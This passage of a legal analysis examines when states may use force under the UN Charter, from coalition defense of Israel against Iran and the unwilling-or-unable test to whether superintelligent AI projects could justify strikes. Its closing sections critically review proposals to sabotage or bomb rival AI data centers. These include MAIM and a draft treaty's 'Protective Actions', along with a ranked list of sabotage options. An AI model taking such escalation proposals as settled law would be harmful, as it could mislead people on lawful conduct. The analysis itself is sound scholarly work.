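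Green describes how Jordan, in 1958, asked Britain and the United States for immediate aid because of a threat from the United Arab Republic, a union of Egypt and Syria. Britain sent troops and justified this by Jordan's appeal. The Soviet Union objected that the request had come after the fact and that the threat was imaginary. The case is a weak precedent for a first strike, because the troops went to Jordan and did not attack the United Arab Republic. Britain needed only Jordan's consent to send them, whereas a coalition that bombs the threatening state needs a right of self-defense.

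### The American claim to be defending Israel

The United States invoked Israel's right of self-defense when it bombed Iran in June 2025, and in 2026 it invoked both Israel's right and its own. Galbraith (2025), in *United States Bombs Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, points out that the American claim depends on whether Israel's strikes were lawful. When those strikes began, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them "unilateral" and said the United States was not involved. American bombers joined nine days later. An ally may join a lawful defense late, but if Israel had no right to attack Iran, the United States could not rely on Israel's right to justify its own strikes.

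The request is the easier part of the claim, because nobody doubts that Israel wanted the help. Galbraith reports that Israel urged the United States to join the attacks of 2025. The US Mission to the United Nations wrote only of "close cooperation" with Israel in its March 2026 letter, but the State Department's April memorandum described the United States as fighting at Israel's request. Tom Ruys, whom Green quotes, has tentatively suggested that close military coordination could be enough to show a victim's approval. Green thinks this would be good policy but finds no practice to support it.

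The armed attack is much harder to establish. Israel had to show either that Iran's missile attacks of 2024 still justified force or that a new attack was imminent. Galbraith writes that the time since 2024 and the scale of Israel's strikes in June 2025 raise significant questions about necessity and proportionality. The argument that a new attack was imminent requires a permissive reading of Article 51 and a loose definition of imminence. At the Security Council, Iran, Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or denied that the American strikes of 2025 were lawful, and only Israel clearly supported the strikes.

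In 2026, the United States also claimed to be protecting its "regional allies and partners," but its letter mentions no request from any of them. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) reports that several countries in the region had tried to dissuade the United States from attacking, and a government cannot claim to be defending countries that urged it not to fight. The Gulf states had a much better claim to ask for help once Iran had fired on them, but that cannot justify the earlier strikes.

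### Partners who lend bases or intelligence

A coalition member can break the law without firing a shot. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible if it knowingly helps another commit an unlawful act that would also be unlawful if the helper committed it. The ICJ recognized this rule as customary law in 2007. Under the Commission's commentary, the helper must also intend to make the act easier, though lawyers disagree about how strictly to apply this requirement. The helper is responsible only for its own contribution to the war.

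The ban on force binds every state, so disputes are usually about what the assisting state knew and intended. A government that shares general information about an adversary's missiles may not know how its ally will use it, but one that supplies coordinates for a planned first strike does, and would struggle to deny that it meant to help.

Lending territory can also be an act of aggression in itself under Article 3(f) of the General Assembly's 1974 definition. Opinio Juris' *Gulf States and Iran* (2026) explains that this requires actual use of the territory to launch attacks, so hosting a foreign base is not enough. Chatham House thinks that even allowing attacks from a base would not necessarily be aggression, because the definition may require deeper involvement. But the host would still risk sharing responsibility for the attack.

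A country that hosts foreign forces also risks being attacked. Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s Use of Force Against Iran* argues that a country attacked from a base in a third country may strike the forces there in self-defense. In June 2025, Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, which protested that the attack violated its sovereignty. In a letter of March 18, 2026, Iran's Mission to the United Nations alleged that American forces had attacked Iran through Kuwait's territory and airspace.

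Britain tried to help its partners without joining the first strike. It initially refused to allow American strikes from its bases, then permitted limited ones on March 1. In a summary of its legal position published at the time, the UK Government (2026) said it was acting in the collective self-defense of regional allies that had asked for support.

The details of Britain's case closely follow the Nicaragua conditions. Britain relied on an "ongoing armed attack," so it did not need to argue that an attack was imminent. *Diego Garcia, Hormuz, and all that* (Orakhelashvili, 2026) reports that Britain's March 7 letter to the Security Council cited requests from at least three Gulf states. Britain later extended the permission to cover missile sites that Iran was using against ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

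Iran replied the next day in a letter that Eghtesad Online's *Iran rejects UK’s self-defense excuse for complicity with US* (2026) prints in full. Its ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, argued as follows:

1. The United States and Israel committed aggression against Iran on February 28.
2. Some third states let them use their territory, which made those states aggressors under Article 3(f).
3. An aggressor has no right of self-defense against a lawful response, so those states could not ask Britain for help.
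4. Britain therefore had no valid request, and its own measures were aggression.

The argument is logical, but its second and third steps are weak. The Gulf states denied that they had allowed attacks from their territory, and Iran would have to prove otherwise for each state that asked Britain for help. Even against a state that had allowed such attacks, Iran could lawfully use only necessary and proportionate force. Just Security lists airports, hotels and a commercial port among the places Iran hit, and concludes that such strikes went beyond self-defense. Those strikes could therefore give the Gulf states a right to defend themselves and ask for help, regardless of what happened on February 28.

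Britain's position is legally sound but hard to put into practice. The same Iranian launcher might threaten Bahrain one day and an American warship the next. Chatham House doubts that anyone could determine in each case which sites had fired at which country. American pilots would also have to spare weapons that threatened only their own forces, or Britain would be helping the campaign it had refused to join.

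The table compares the main kinds of help, assuming that the coalition's first strike is unlawful.

| What the partner does | Legal exposure |
|---|---|
| Hosts a base that the attackers do not use | None under Article 3(f) |
| Shares general intelligence | Low, unless it knows of the planned strike and means to help |
| Supplies targets for the strike | Probably responsible for aiding it |
| Lets aircraft attack from its base | Responsible for aiding the strike and possibly for aggression; the target may hit the forces there |
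| Shoots down missiles aimed at uninvolved neighbors | Lawful if the neighbors asked, but the partner may become a party to that conflict |

A coalition that plans to strike first may therefore lose partners before it acts. A government that doubts the legal case has a reason to refuse the use of its bases, as Britain did, even if it wants the target disarmed.

### What the Security Council can authorize

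Only the Council can give a coalition a right that none of its members already has, because it can act on a "threat to the peace" without waiting for an attack. The Council has interpreted that phrase broadly. In January 1992, its members declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction such a threat, and in 2014 the Council said the same of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa.

After finding a threat, the Council can order sanctions under Article 41 or use force under Article 42. It does not have to try sanctions first if it considers they would be inadequate. The Charter's founders expected members to make troops available to the Council, but no state has concluded the necessary agreement. The Council therefore authorizes willing states to act, usually with the phrase "all necessary means" or "all necessary measures."

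In 2011, for example, the Council authorized force in Libya to protect civilians before the worst harm had happened. Government forces were advancing on the rebel city of Benghazi, and many governments feared a massacre. The vote was ten to none, with China, Russia, Germany, India and Brazil abstaining, and a coalition began bombing two days later. Russia and China later complained that the coalition had used the mandate to help overthrow the government, and the experience made them more suspicious of similar proposals. A coalition has only the authority that the Council gives it, so permission to remove one danger does not allow it to overthrow a government.

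The Council has been more cautious about weapons programs. It imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran over theirs but did not authorize force against either country. It could lawfully have authorized force if no permanent member had vetoed it.

A veto can also protect the coalition. When the Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbors, it did not mention the strikes of February 28. *The Best Available Self-Defense* (Opinio Juris, 2026) attributes this omission to the American veto. Self-defense is meant to last only until the Council acts, and the article argues that this arrangement fails when a permanent member is among the states using force, leaving its opponent only "self-help."

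Deadlock in the Security Council does not widen any state's legal right to use force. A state under attack can continue to defend itself, but a state that faces only a distant danger still has no permission to use force. Nor does the Council authorize a war by failing to condemn it. In March 1999, two days after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia without authorization, the Council rejected a draft demanding an end to the bombing, by twelve votes to three. Some supporters of the war treated the vote as approval, but governments may have had many reasons for voting against the draft.

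### What the General Assembly can do instead

In 1950, frustrated by Soviet vetoes, the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution. It allows the Assembly to meet in an emergency session and recommend collective measures if a veto stops the Security Council from acting. Nine Council members can call such a session, and permanent members cannot veto the call.

The resolution is less useful to a coalition that wants to act first than it may appear. It allows the Assembly to recommend measures in response to a threat to the peace, but the Assembly may recommend armed force only after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, so someone must already have used force. The Assembly also cannot order action, only recommend it. In 1962, the ICJ advised that coercive action is for the Security Council, although the Assembly can organize peacekeeping with the consent of the states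 concerned.

The closest the General Assembly has come to supporting a war was in Korea. In February 1951, it found that China had committed aggression there and asked all states to keep assisting the UN forces. But those forces were already defending South Korea against an invasion, under resolutions that the Security Council had passed in 1950 while the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings.

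The Assembly has also used its emergency powers against a coalition. In 1956, Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after it nationalized the Suez Canal. Britain and France vetoed action in the Council, so the Council's other members called an emergency session, where the Assembly urged a cease-fire by 64 votes to 5. A coalition that asks the Assembly for support therefore risks a majority vote against it.

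A favorable vote could still show that many governments accepted the evidence of a threat, and it could encourage them to impose sanctions. On the prevailing view, however, it would not make an otherwise unlawful strike lawful.

### Regional organizations

The Charter encourages regional organizations to settle local disputes peacefully, but Article 53 bars them from taking "enforcement action" without the Security Council's authorization. Their members can still defend one another under Article 51, so NATO does not need the Council's permission to respond to an armed attack on a member.

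Governments have looked for ways around Article 53. During the Cuban missile crisis, American lawyers argued that the quarantine was not enforcement action because the OAS had only recommended it. That reading would make the rule easy to evade, because any organization could recommend a war instead of ordering one.

Another argument is that the Security Council can approve an operation afterward. In August 1990, a Nigerian-led force from the Economic Community of West African States intervened in Liberia's civil war without the Council's authorization. In 1992, the Council commended the organization's efforts to restore peace. Some lawyers regard this as retroactive authorization, but the Council did not say so. Even if later approval can make an illegal intervention lawful, a coalition cannot know when it attacks whether it will get that approval. Liberia was also a collapsing state whose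 neighbors were trying to stop an ongoing war, so the case is a weak precedent for attacking first.

### Can states agree to force in advance?

A state can invite foreign troops onto its territory, and it may be able to do so years ahead, through a treaty that lets other members use force if it breaks an important promise. This advance consent becomes problematic if the state's government objects when the other members are about to act.

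The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus is the best-known example. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the new country's independence and constitution. If anyone broke the treaty, the three were to consult. If they could not act together, each reserved the right "to take action with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" the treaty had created.

On July 15, 1974, officers backed by Greece's military government overthrew the president of Cyprus. Turkey asked Britain to act jointly, Britain declined, and Turkish troops landed on July 20. Turkey said the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee gave it the right to intervene. Cyprus had long argued that the "action" allowed by the treaty could not include force, because the UN Charter would forbid it. On the day of the landing, the Security Council demanded an immediate end to foreign military intervention, but it did not rule on what the treaty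 meant.

Even on Turkey's reading, the treaty gave it limited legal justification. The coup collapsed within days, and a constitutional successor took office on July 23. But Turkey began a second offensive in August and occupied more than a third of the island, which is hard to describe as restoring the arrangements of 1960. Guarantors can easily abuse a clause that lets each of them judge for itself when to intervene and when to leave.

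Article 4(h) of the African Union's founding treaty, adopted in 2000, gives the organization a right to intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. The heads of state and government must decide together, so no neighboring state can act under the article alone.

The Union has never used the article to send troops against a government's wishes. It came close in December 2015, when its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi and gave the government four days to accept it. Burundi refused and said it would treat the troops as invaders. The next month, the heads of state declined to send them. Governments that have agreed to intervention in principle may still be reluctant to order it against a fellow member.

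Supporters of Article 4(h) argue that members consented freely and cannot withdraw that consent just when the treaty is supposed to protect their people, since a government committing genocide is very unlikely to renew it. This argument is serious, and it suits Article 4(h) better than the Cyprus treaty because the triggers are narrow and the decision is collective. The counterargument is that force falls outside the ban only while the host state agrees to it. If the government objects, an intervention looks like ordinary enforcement action, which requires Security Council authorization under Article 53. In 2005 the African Union accepted that regional interventions should have the Council's approval, but said that in urgent cases this could come "after the fact."

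The Charter also limits what members can promise. Under Article 103, obligations under the Charter prevail over those in any other treaty, so a treaty right to attack cannot excuse a breach of Article 2(4). The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm. Defenders of advance consent answer that there is no conflict, because force used with consent does not breach the ban. Their argument is strongest while the host state still consents and is hardest to sustain when its army is resisting.

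The ICJ was skeptical of a similar idea in the Nicaragua case. The United States accused Nicaragua's government of breaking promises about elections that it had made to the Organization of American States. The Court found no binding promise and added that breaking one would not have justified force. It also held that the United States could not use means on the organization's behalf that the organization itself could not use. The alleged promise contained no clause on force, so the ruling does not decide what a treaty with an express clause could allow. But a coalition cannot treat an ordinary promise to disarm or accept inspections as permission to attack if the promise is broken.

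None of these arguments from consent works against a state that never signed. A treaty does not bind an outsider without its agreement, and two countries cannot waive a third country's right not to be attacked. The Court held in the Nicaragua case that no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted one. A country that stays out of an arms treaty may therefore lawfully build what the members have banned, and the same reasoning would protect a country that refused to join a treaty against superintelligent AI. The members could agree on when they considered the danger intolerable, but they could still lawfully use force against that country only after an armed attack, under a very broad reading of imminence, or with nine votes and no veto in the Security Council.

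## Can force be used against a firm or private group in another state?

A coalition may fear an attack by a company or an armed group instead of a government. Suppose Orland, the threatened country in the earlier example, learns that a private firm in Tarsia is building armed drones to attack Orland's cities. If Orland bombed the firm, it would be bombing Tarsia's territory, even though Tarsia's government may have done nothing wrong. Article 2(4) protects that territory, so Orland must justify the strike to Tarsia whatever the firm intends.

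O'Connell, Tams and Tladi (2019), in *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors*, call this problem "asymmetry." The rules on force apply between states. A private group that attacks a state does not itself breach Article 2(4), and a state that strikes back breaches it only because the group is on another state's territory. Pirates on the high seas are outside any state's territory, so special rules apply to them. Orland therefore has to explain both why the firm is dangerous and why Tarsia must accept the strike.

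Governments used to justify force against private groups in other states by claiming necessity, armed reprisal or "hot pursuit" across a border, which South Africa and Southern Rhodesia relied on in the 1970s and 1980s. O'Connell and colleagues find that these claims have fallen out of use. When the host state has not consented and the Security Council has not authorized force, governments now rely on self-defense because the Charter expressly allows it, but they then have to show an armed attack.

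### When a private act counts as the state's own

Orland's problem would largely disappear if the firm's attack were legally Tarsia's own act. A state is responsible for private conduct that it instructs, directs or controls, though not for everything its citizens and companies do. If Tarsia's defense ministry hires the firm to launch the drones, Tarsia has attacked Orland.

A state is also responsible for a company that exercises public powers under the state's law, but only for the use of those powers. For example, an arrest by a private railway's police officers is an act of the state, but the railway's sale of a ticket is not.

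International law does not attribute a firm's conduct to a state merely because the state licenses or registers the firm or owns some of its shares. A government that licenses a firm permits its activity as part of ordinary regulation, without ordering the firm to do anything or giving it public authority.

The ICJ has set a high standard for control. In the Nicaragua case, the United States had financed, trained and equipped the rebels, but the court did not hold it responsible for their abuses because nobody had proved that American officials controlled the operations in which the abuses occurred.

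The ICJ took the same approach in *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). Uganda had trained and armed a Congolese rebel group led by Jean-Pierre Bemba. The Court found no evidence that Uganda had created the group or controlled how Bemba used the help, so it did not attribute the group's conduct to Uganda. It held that Uganda had nevertheless broken the law by providing the training and weapons. The Court added that, under customary law, a state must not acquiesce in organized activities on its territory that are directed at violence in another country.

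| What the host government does | Is the private attack its own act? | Has it broken the law anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Orders, directs or controls the attack | Yes | Yes |
| Trains and arms attackers it does not control | No | Yes |
| Knowingly tolerates preparations for the attack | No | Yes |
| Licenses a business that later turns violent | No | Not by granting the license |

Under the Nicaragua judgment, a host state can itself commit an armed attack if it is substantially involved in sending the attackers, but not if it merely tolerates them. If Tarsia knows about the drones and does nothing, it has not attacked Orland, but Orland can demand that Tarsia stop the firm and can claim compensation for any harm.

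### What the International Court of Justice has said

If the host state is not responsible, self-defense is available only if a private group can commit an "armed attack" on its own. The ICJ's 2004 advisory opinion, *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall in the OPT*, seems at first to rule this out. Israel had defended its barrier in the occupied West Bank as self-defense against terrorism. The judges replied that Article 51 recognizes the right "in the case of armed attack by one State against another State." They found Article 51 irrelevant because Israel had not blamed a foreign state for the attacks.

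The Court also gave a narrower reason. The threat came from inside territory Israel controlled, unlike the situation the Security Council had addressed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. An article in *JUSTICE* argues that this makes the passage ambiguous, because the Court would not have needed to say where the threat came from if only states could commit armed attacks.

Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected that nothing in the text of Article 51 limits self-defense to attacks by states. She thought the limit came from the Court's own judgment in the Nicaragua case, which she accepted as the law at the time despite her reservations. She still voted against the barrier, partly because Israel had not explained why the route was necessary and proportionate.

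The ICJ was more cautious in the Congo case a year later. The judges rejected Uganda's claim because the rebels' raids were not attributable to the Congolese government, and said they did not need to decide whether the law allows self-defense against "large-scale attacks by irregular forces." They probably would not have left this question open if they thought the 2004 opinion had settled it.

This gives a government little legal support for a planned strike. Uganda also said it was fighting rebels, but the Court found its intervention was a grave violation of the ban on force.

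### How lawyers read the resolutions of September 2001

The day after al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States, the Security Council recognized the right of self-defense in Resolution 1368, and it reaffirmed that right in Resolution 1373 on September 28. Many lawyers conclude that the Council accepted self-defense against a private group, since al-Qaeda was not a state.

The resolutions also support a narrower reading. The Council mentioned self-defense only in the preambles, did not name an attacker and did not authorize force. The binding part of Resolution 1373 concerns law enforcement, requiring states to cut off money for terrorists, deny them safe haven and bring them to justice. The timing makes it hard to believe the Council thought self-defense was irrelevant to al-Qaeda, but its members did not say when a country that shelters such a group must accept foreign bombing.

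The article in *JUSTICE* also concludes that states can use self-defense to prevent "reasonably foreseeable attacks from the same origin," because the September 11 attacks were already over and the Council would otherwise have had no reason to mention self-defense. This inference is plausible, but it requires an attacker that has already struck, so it does not support a government that wants to bomb a firm with no record of violence.

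### The unwilling or unable test

Supporters of self-defense against private groups have to explain why the host state must accept a strike on its territory. Most rely on the "unwilling or unable" test. Under this test, a state attacked by a private group may use force against the group in another country, without that country's consent, if the government there will not or cannot stop the group.

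Isabelle Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (2023) summarizes earlier research by Ashley Deeks that traces the test to the law of neutrality. A neutral country must stop warring armies from using its territory as a base. If it fails, their enemy may act against them there. Britain made a similar argument about the *Caroline*. But neutrality law governs wars between states, so it does not clearly cover private groups.

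Terranova also reports a 2016 survey by Deeks and Elena Chachko of what governments had said about the test.

| Position | Governments |
|---|---|
| Had openly used the test | Australia, Canada, Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Netherlands, Russia, Turkey, United Kingdom, United States |
| Had used similar reasoning | Belgium, Iran, South Africa |
| Had used force but given no legal reason or a different one | Fourteen entries, including France, Egypt, India and Jordan |
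| Had rejected the test | Cuba, Ecuador, Syria, Venezuela |

Russia's place in the first row is misleading. In 2002, it used the test's language when discussing Chechen rebels in Georgia. But in 2014, when the United States used the same argument in Syria, Russia said that such operations required the host government's consent or the Council's approval. Without Russia, the list of open supporters has nine of the UN's 193 members, too few to show a general practice.

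Governments that reject the test object that it lets the attacked state judge, with no outside check, whether another country is willing and able to stop the threat. In practice, powerful countries can use the test against weaker ones and rarely have it used against them. Askar and Hamilton (2025) ask students in the teaching guide *Jus Ad Bellum* what should happen if a rival power claimed a right to strike a private group on American soil. A government that would reject that claim should hesitate to make the same claim about Tarsia.

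### Islamic State in Syria

The most important use of the test began in 2014, when the Islamic State group held large parts of Iraq and Syria. Iraq asked for help, and the United States bombed the group in both countries. The United States told the UN that Syria "cannot and will not confront these safe havens effectively itself." The Lieber Institute's *Enduringly Unwilling and Unable* recounts that American troops fought in Syria against its government's will.

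Other coalition members gave different reasons. Belgium stressed that Syria no longer had effective control of the area the group occupied. This argument is narrower because it would not apply to a government that controls its territory but has weak police. France, Denmark and Norway cited Security Council resolutions condemning the group. In Resolution 2249, adopted in November 2015, the Council called for "all necessary measures," but only "in compliance with international law," so it did not settle whether the bombing was lawful.

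Syria replied that nobody could rely on Article 51 to act on its territory without coordinating with its government. Syria was itself fighting the Islamic State group and had allowed Russia to help, which made it hard to call Syria simply unwilling.

The dispute lost its practical importance in Syria after a new government took power. That government joined the coalition in November 2025. The next month, after an attack killed three Americans, the United States struck more than 70 targets with Syria's public support. Just Security's *Operation Hawkeye Strike* (2025) concludes that the test is dormant in Syria while this consent lasts, and that it "remains controversial."

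Even governments that accept the 2014 campaign against the Islamic State group as a precedent cannot easily apply it to a firm. The group governed territory, fielded an army and was already attacking Iraq, so its position was very different from that of a company in a country with working courts and police.

### When there is neither an attack nor an attacking state

Orland wants to act before the firm launches its drones, so it would have to establish four things:

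1. Article 51 covers attacks by private groups even if no state is responsible.
2. It also covers attacks that have not begun.
3. The firm's attack is imminent and would be grave enough to count as an armed attack.
4. Tarsia will not or cannot stop the firm in time.

States disagree about both legal points, and a government that accepts one may reject the other. Germany, for example, has used the "unwilling or unable" test but rejects force against an attacker who has not yet initiated the attack. Fewer governments would therefore accept Orland's whole argument than support either half of it.

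Orland also has to predict whether the firm will attack and whether Tarsia would stop it. Suppose Orland is 80 percent sure that the firm will attack and 70 percent sure that Tarsia would fail to stop it. If the two are independent, the chance that Orland is right about both is only 56 percent. There is a 44 percent chance that it would be bombing Tarsia needlessly, because the firm had no such plan or the Tarsian police would have stopped the attack.

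After an attack, other governments can see what the group has done and how the host state has responded. Before an attack, Orland could call almost any foreign company a future attacker and almost any government too slow to act. The more flexible factors for judging imminence do not solve this problem, because lawyers devised them mainly for terrorist groups that had attacked before. Askar and Hamilton suggest that their students consider strict time limits and outside verification to prevent abuse.

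Some lawyers who support self-defense against private groups still reject using force against a group only because it is able to attack. Just Security defends the strikes on the Islamic State group but says that an adversary's acquisition of the means to attack does not justify force. On that view, Orland could not bomb the factory just because the firm had built drones that could reach Orland's cities.

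### Would AI make poor countries "unable"?

Terranova argues that AI in private hands will make the unwilling or unable test more dangerous for poor countries. She expects armed groups to acquire AI weapons because the technology is becoming cheaper and easier to buy. In a UN survey she cites, 44 percent of the experts thought terrorists were very likely to use AI maliciously, and the other 56 percent thought it somewhat likely. She also cites a count of 440 cases of private groups attacking with armed drones.

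Defending against such weapons costs far more than acquiring them. A country may need radar, interceptors and trained staff across its whole territory, while the attackers need only one launch site. Terranova notes that many of the least developed countries struggle even to provide affordable internet access. If a group with AI-guided drones set up there, the government probably could not stop it, and a richer country could then claim a right to use force. The poorest countries would lose much of the Charter's protection through no fault of their own.

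She therefore wants to drop the word "unable" from the test, preferably for every kind of threat. A host state that lacks the means to stop a group but accepts help would keep its protection. The attacked state would have to offer help first, and could act alone only if the host refused to deal with the group or to accept enough help. If states keep "unable" in the test, she proposes that the attacked state have to present evidence, for example in its Article 51 letter, that it can deal with the threat better than the host can.

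This would be an improvement because it would force governments to talk to the host before bombing it and give a poor country a way to avoid an attack. But Terranova's proposal would leave the most important decision with the attacked state. The host would only have to accept help that could "reasonably" meet the threat, but the attacked state could go further without consent if it later found the help inadequate. Suppose Tarsia accepts Orland's radar and technicians but refuses its soldiers. Orland could say that only soldiers will be enough and call Tarsia unwilling.

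Her argument may also apply to rich countries. If AI attacks become hard for anyone to detect, a wealthy government may fail to stop one launched from its territory, and its neighbors could call it "unable" under the present test. Such governments might have their own reasons to support a narrower rule.

### Regulators, courts and consent

A firm is usually much easier to stop by legal means than an armed group in a desert, because the police can reach a firm's premises, bank accounts and managers. This matters for self-defense, since force is not necessary if Tarsia's authorities can stop the attack.

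Orland could first give its evidence to Tarsia's government and ask the relevant regulator to inspect the firm, suspend its license or block a shipment. The regulator can act quickly, but only within its powers under Tarsia's law. Orland cannot give the regulator orders, and Tarsia may suspect that Orland is trying to damage a competitor.

If the firm is planning an attack, Tarsia can probably search its premises and prosecute its managers. Terranova cites a list of questions for judging whether a host state is doing its duty, including whether it criminalizes such attacks, investigates them, and prosecutes or extradites those responsible. A host state that does these things is hard to call unwilling.

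Orland could also charge the managers under its own law and request their extradition. Extradition usually requires a treaty and conduct that is a crime in both countries. Many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens, and the process can take years. Nobody can extradite a company, so even a successful request might leave the factory running under new managers. A search or a court order to stop work would be more useful in an emergency.

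These methods work badly if the firm's activity is dangerous but legal. Tarsia would then have to change its law, which it may be unwilling to do. The Security Council can require such changes. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, it ordered all states to adopt laws banning private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

If Tarsia needs help, it can invite foreign police, technicians or even troops, but they must stay within the limits of its consent. The Congo allowed Ugandan forces to fight rebels near the border between the two countries. The ICJ found that this consent was limited to that area and purpose, and that the Congo could withdraw it without formality. The Congo later agreed to a timetable for foreign troops to leave, but the court did not treat this as consent for them to stay in the meantime.

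Just Security warns that a state that gives in when it has no real choice has not consented. If Orland tells Tarsia to approve an air strike or suffer one anyway, Tarsia's approval does not make the strike lawful.

Tarsia also cannot authorize Orland to use force that Tarsia could not lawfully use itself. Syria could invite foreign air strikes on the Islamic State group because Syria was in an armed conflict with the group. A country that is not in an armed conflict with a suspected firm has to follow the rules for police work, which allow lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Tarsia could let Orland's experts join a raid on the factory and dismantle the drones, but it could not normally invite Orland to bomb the building with the staff inside.

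## Could preparing a dangerous AI system justify force in self-defense?

The drone firm in Tarsia was building a weapon to use against Orland. The threat a government sees in an advanced AI system is often less definite. The developers may only want a product to sell, there may be no planned attack, and any harm might be accidental. A dangerous project is not in itself an armed attack under Article 51, so a government that wants to bomb a data center has to connect the data center to an attack that someone will carry out. Several writers on AI policy nevertheless assume that states may use force against such projects. Their main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task.

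### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In a 2025 paper, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang predicted that great powers would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain sole control of superintelligence. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM a state would act before being attacked, as soon as it regarded a rival's project as an imminent threat.

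Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ranks the actions a state might take, from cyberattacks and covert sabotage, through assassinating researchers and firing missiles at data centers, to nuclear explosions. Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that such threats or attacks will delay American AI development by at least six months. Cyberattacks are already common between rivals, but physical strikes on another country's civilian AI projects would be far outside current norms.

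Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, make the legal-sounding claim that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war." Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defense for aggression. They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the one coercing others, because it could quickly invent weapons that disarm its rivals, perhaps even nuclear powers. They expect norms to become more tolerant of sabotage as governments understand the danger.

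That does not describe the present law, though it may be a good prediction. The UN Charter's test for self-defense is an armed attack, not an "act of war," and the International Court of Justice held in the Nicaragua case that states may arm themselves as they like unless they have agreed to limits. A "bid for complete power" is also too broad a category. It could include a country using AI to become so rich that others had to follow its wishes, even though economic pressure is not force.

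The RAND researchers' complaint about coercion has a legal basis that Hendrycks and Khoja do not address. Article 2(4) forbids threats of force as well as force itself, and the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. If bombing a rival's data center would be illegal, so would a declared policy of doing it, even if the policy deterred the rival and no attack took place.

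Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter a rival even if nobody knows who did it, but covert sabotage would do little to change the norms. A government that hides its role cannot send the Security Council an Article 51 letter, so other states would have no legal claim to accept or reject, as when Israel stayed silent after the Al-Kibar strike.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates RAND's practical objections, most of which also matter legally. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, so there would be no obvious moment when a threat became imminent. He doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could be reliable enough to justify a war. He also argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and such an attack could not easily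 pass the test of proportionality.

### A draft treaty that permits force

In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on advanced AI whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of building superintelligence soon. Two years later, several of its researchers turned Yudkowsky's idea into treaty language. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs using more than 10^24 computing operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and restrict some research.

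Article XII of the draft allows "Protective Actions" against violators, including cyber operations, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Its first paragraph cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and states that self-defense "may require pre-emptive actions" to prevent the development of superintelligence.

A member may act if there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is conducting, or "imminently intends to conduct," activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Here, "imminently" refers to the start of a forbidden project rather than to an attack. A member could strike before the project had begun, when it had produced nothing that could hurt anyone. "Credible evidence" is also a weaker standard than the high degree of confidence that Bethlehem required for anticipatory self-defense.

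The draft contains several safeguards:

- Members must treat force as a last resort. Except in emergencies, they must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.
- The action must be necessary and proportionate. Members must minimize harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements."
- Nobody may use an action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime or extracting resources.
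- The acting state must publish a statement that identifies its targets and sets out the conditions under which it will stop.
- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, the owner has given up or destroyed the hardware, or the acting state itself decides that the threat is over.

The public statement is the best of these. American aims in the 2026 war with Iran kept changing, and a government that had to publish its conditions for stopping could not change those aims as easily. The emergency exception is the weakest, because the state that wants to strike decides whether it has time to try alternatives. The rule on civilians also seems looser than the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, whatever the mission requires.

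A member can strike without permission from the Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, which reviews each action afterward. If the Council finds that an action was unnecessary or badly targeted, it can demand more monitoring, make the state that acted give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or even recommend Protective Actions against it. *Article XII* in If Anyone Builds It, a variant of the text, adds a report to a conference of all the parties. The Council decides on inspections by consensus. If it judges Protective Actions the same way, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

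Scher and colleagues also drafted a faster procedure for disputes. A member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. They hope members will wait for the result but accept that no agreement can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires.

### What the draft could do against an outsider

Article XII expressly covers countries that never joined the treaty and those that have left. Because a treaty cannot bind outsiders, though, the article would give members no right to attack them. Members would promise each other not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or retaliate for it, but outsiders would have made no such promise. If members bombed an outsider unlawfully, it could defend itself and ask other outsiders for help.

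A treaty with very wide membership could still matter as evidence that many governments read Article 51 as covering the development of superintelligence. But such evidence counts only if it shows agreement among the Charter's parties, which include nearly every country, so objections from a few important states would weaken the argument considerably.

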